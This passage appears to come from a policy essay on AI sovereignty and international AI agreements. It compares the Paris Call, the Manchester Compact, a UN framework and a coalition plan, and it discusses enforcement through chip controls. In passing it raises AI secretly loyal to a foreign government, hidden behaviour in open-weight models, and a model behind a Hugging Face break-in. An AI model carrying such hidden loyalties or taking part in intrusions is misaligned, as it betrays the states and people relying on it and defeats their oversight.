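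Dependence on foreign AI threatens the state's monopoly on force more in policing than in defence. If the police could not work without the AI, the supplier or its government could stop the law from being enforced by withdrawing it. The state would still be stronger than any gang, but only as long as the supplier and its government allowed it. The state might then drop a lawful order, such as the arrest of one of the supplier's employees, for fear of losing access. The United States used similar leverage in March 2025, when it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia.

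AI that was secretly loyal to a foreign government would be worse for a state than AI that a foreign supplier could switch off. The foreign government could decide whom the state's police arrested, and the state would lose its authority as well as its independence, perhaps without knowing it.

A state can reduce these risks without building a frontier model. It can run open-weight models on its own computers, where nobody can disconnect them, though they will be some months behind the best models and may still contain hidden behaviour. It can also buy from suppliers in several countries and keep enough officers who can work without AI. Some states have leverage because the United States depends on them for hardware. The Netherlands makes machines that the best chip factories need, and Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Israel are also important suppliers. An American government that cut these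 states off would risk its own supply. A poor country has no such leverage. Several mid-sized states could build a model together, which would give each of them a say but make each dependent on its partners.

### Agreements without a world police force

Four recent proposals try to reduce the dangers through cooperation. They differ in who would take part, but none creates an authority that could compel a superpower.

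| Proposal | Who is bound | To what | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikow's coalition | Governments that join, beginning with the United States and Britain | Joint study of the worst threats and work on defences | Each government at home, perhaps with export controls on chips |
| Paris Call | The states and companies that signed | Common tests, incident alerts and ways to shut models down | National authorities |
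| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree in 2027 | Human control, incident reports and independent safety checks | Not yet decided |
| UN framework | Member states that accept it | Management of AI risks, with details still to negotiate | Some form of independent oversight |

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a small group of trusted allies, led by the American and British AI institutes. The group would study what hostile states could do with advanced AI, building dangerous models itself if necessary, and develop defences. A larger group of countries that supply chips could share the benefits of AI with states that accept safety rules, and China would be welcome to join it. National governments would still regulate their own companies. Eric Schmidt co-authored both this paper and the MAIM proposal.

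The small group is realistic because its members already trust one another and want the same information. By December 2024 the two institutes had begun testing models from three leading companies before release. But the plan relies heavily on the US government, which has since made much of its testing secret. The coalition could also worsen the security dilemma, because China might not believe that dangerous models built by its rivals were only for defence.

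The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 includes companies as well as states. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. An early news report counted six states and ten companies. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, which would cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

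The promises on testing are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in practice they may decide when that is. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the agreement sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks effective enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks.

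Britain hopes to bring in the larger powers through its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but it works by consensus and cannot punish a member that breaks a promise. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), Britain's planned Manchester Compact would ask members to report incidents, have outsiders check that AI systems are safe, and make sure people can step in. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that nobody has reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. States that sincerely promise to keep humans in control could therefore still fail to do so.

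Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Common rules would spare British companies a disadvantage, but waiting for them delays a British law. Such a law could bind part of Google, which did not sign the Paris Call, because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

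On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year. The UN has the widest membership, but a General Assembly resolution would not be binding, and the United States or China could veto Security Council action. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

A year could still be enough for an agreement on reporting. Five months after Chernobyl, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could cause harm across borders. It let each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty would probably treat military systems the same way. Limits on the technology itself take longer. Zelikow and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear arms control agreement.

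Limits would also need enforcement, and Brundage thinks control over chips could provide some of it. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so suppliers could require buyers to accept inspections, and could stop deliveries or disable the chips remotely if a buyer cheated. Trade sanctions would come next, then, in extreme cases, military action by a coalition. Unlike the sabotage in MAIM, these penalties would apply only after the target broke a rule that states had agreed in advance, so it would know how to avoid them. They could work well against a small state or a company, but would be much weaker against the United States, which designs most of the chips, or China, which is learning to make its own.
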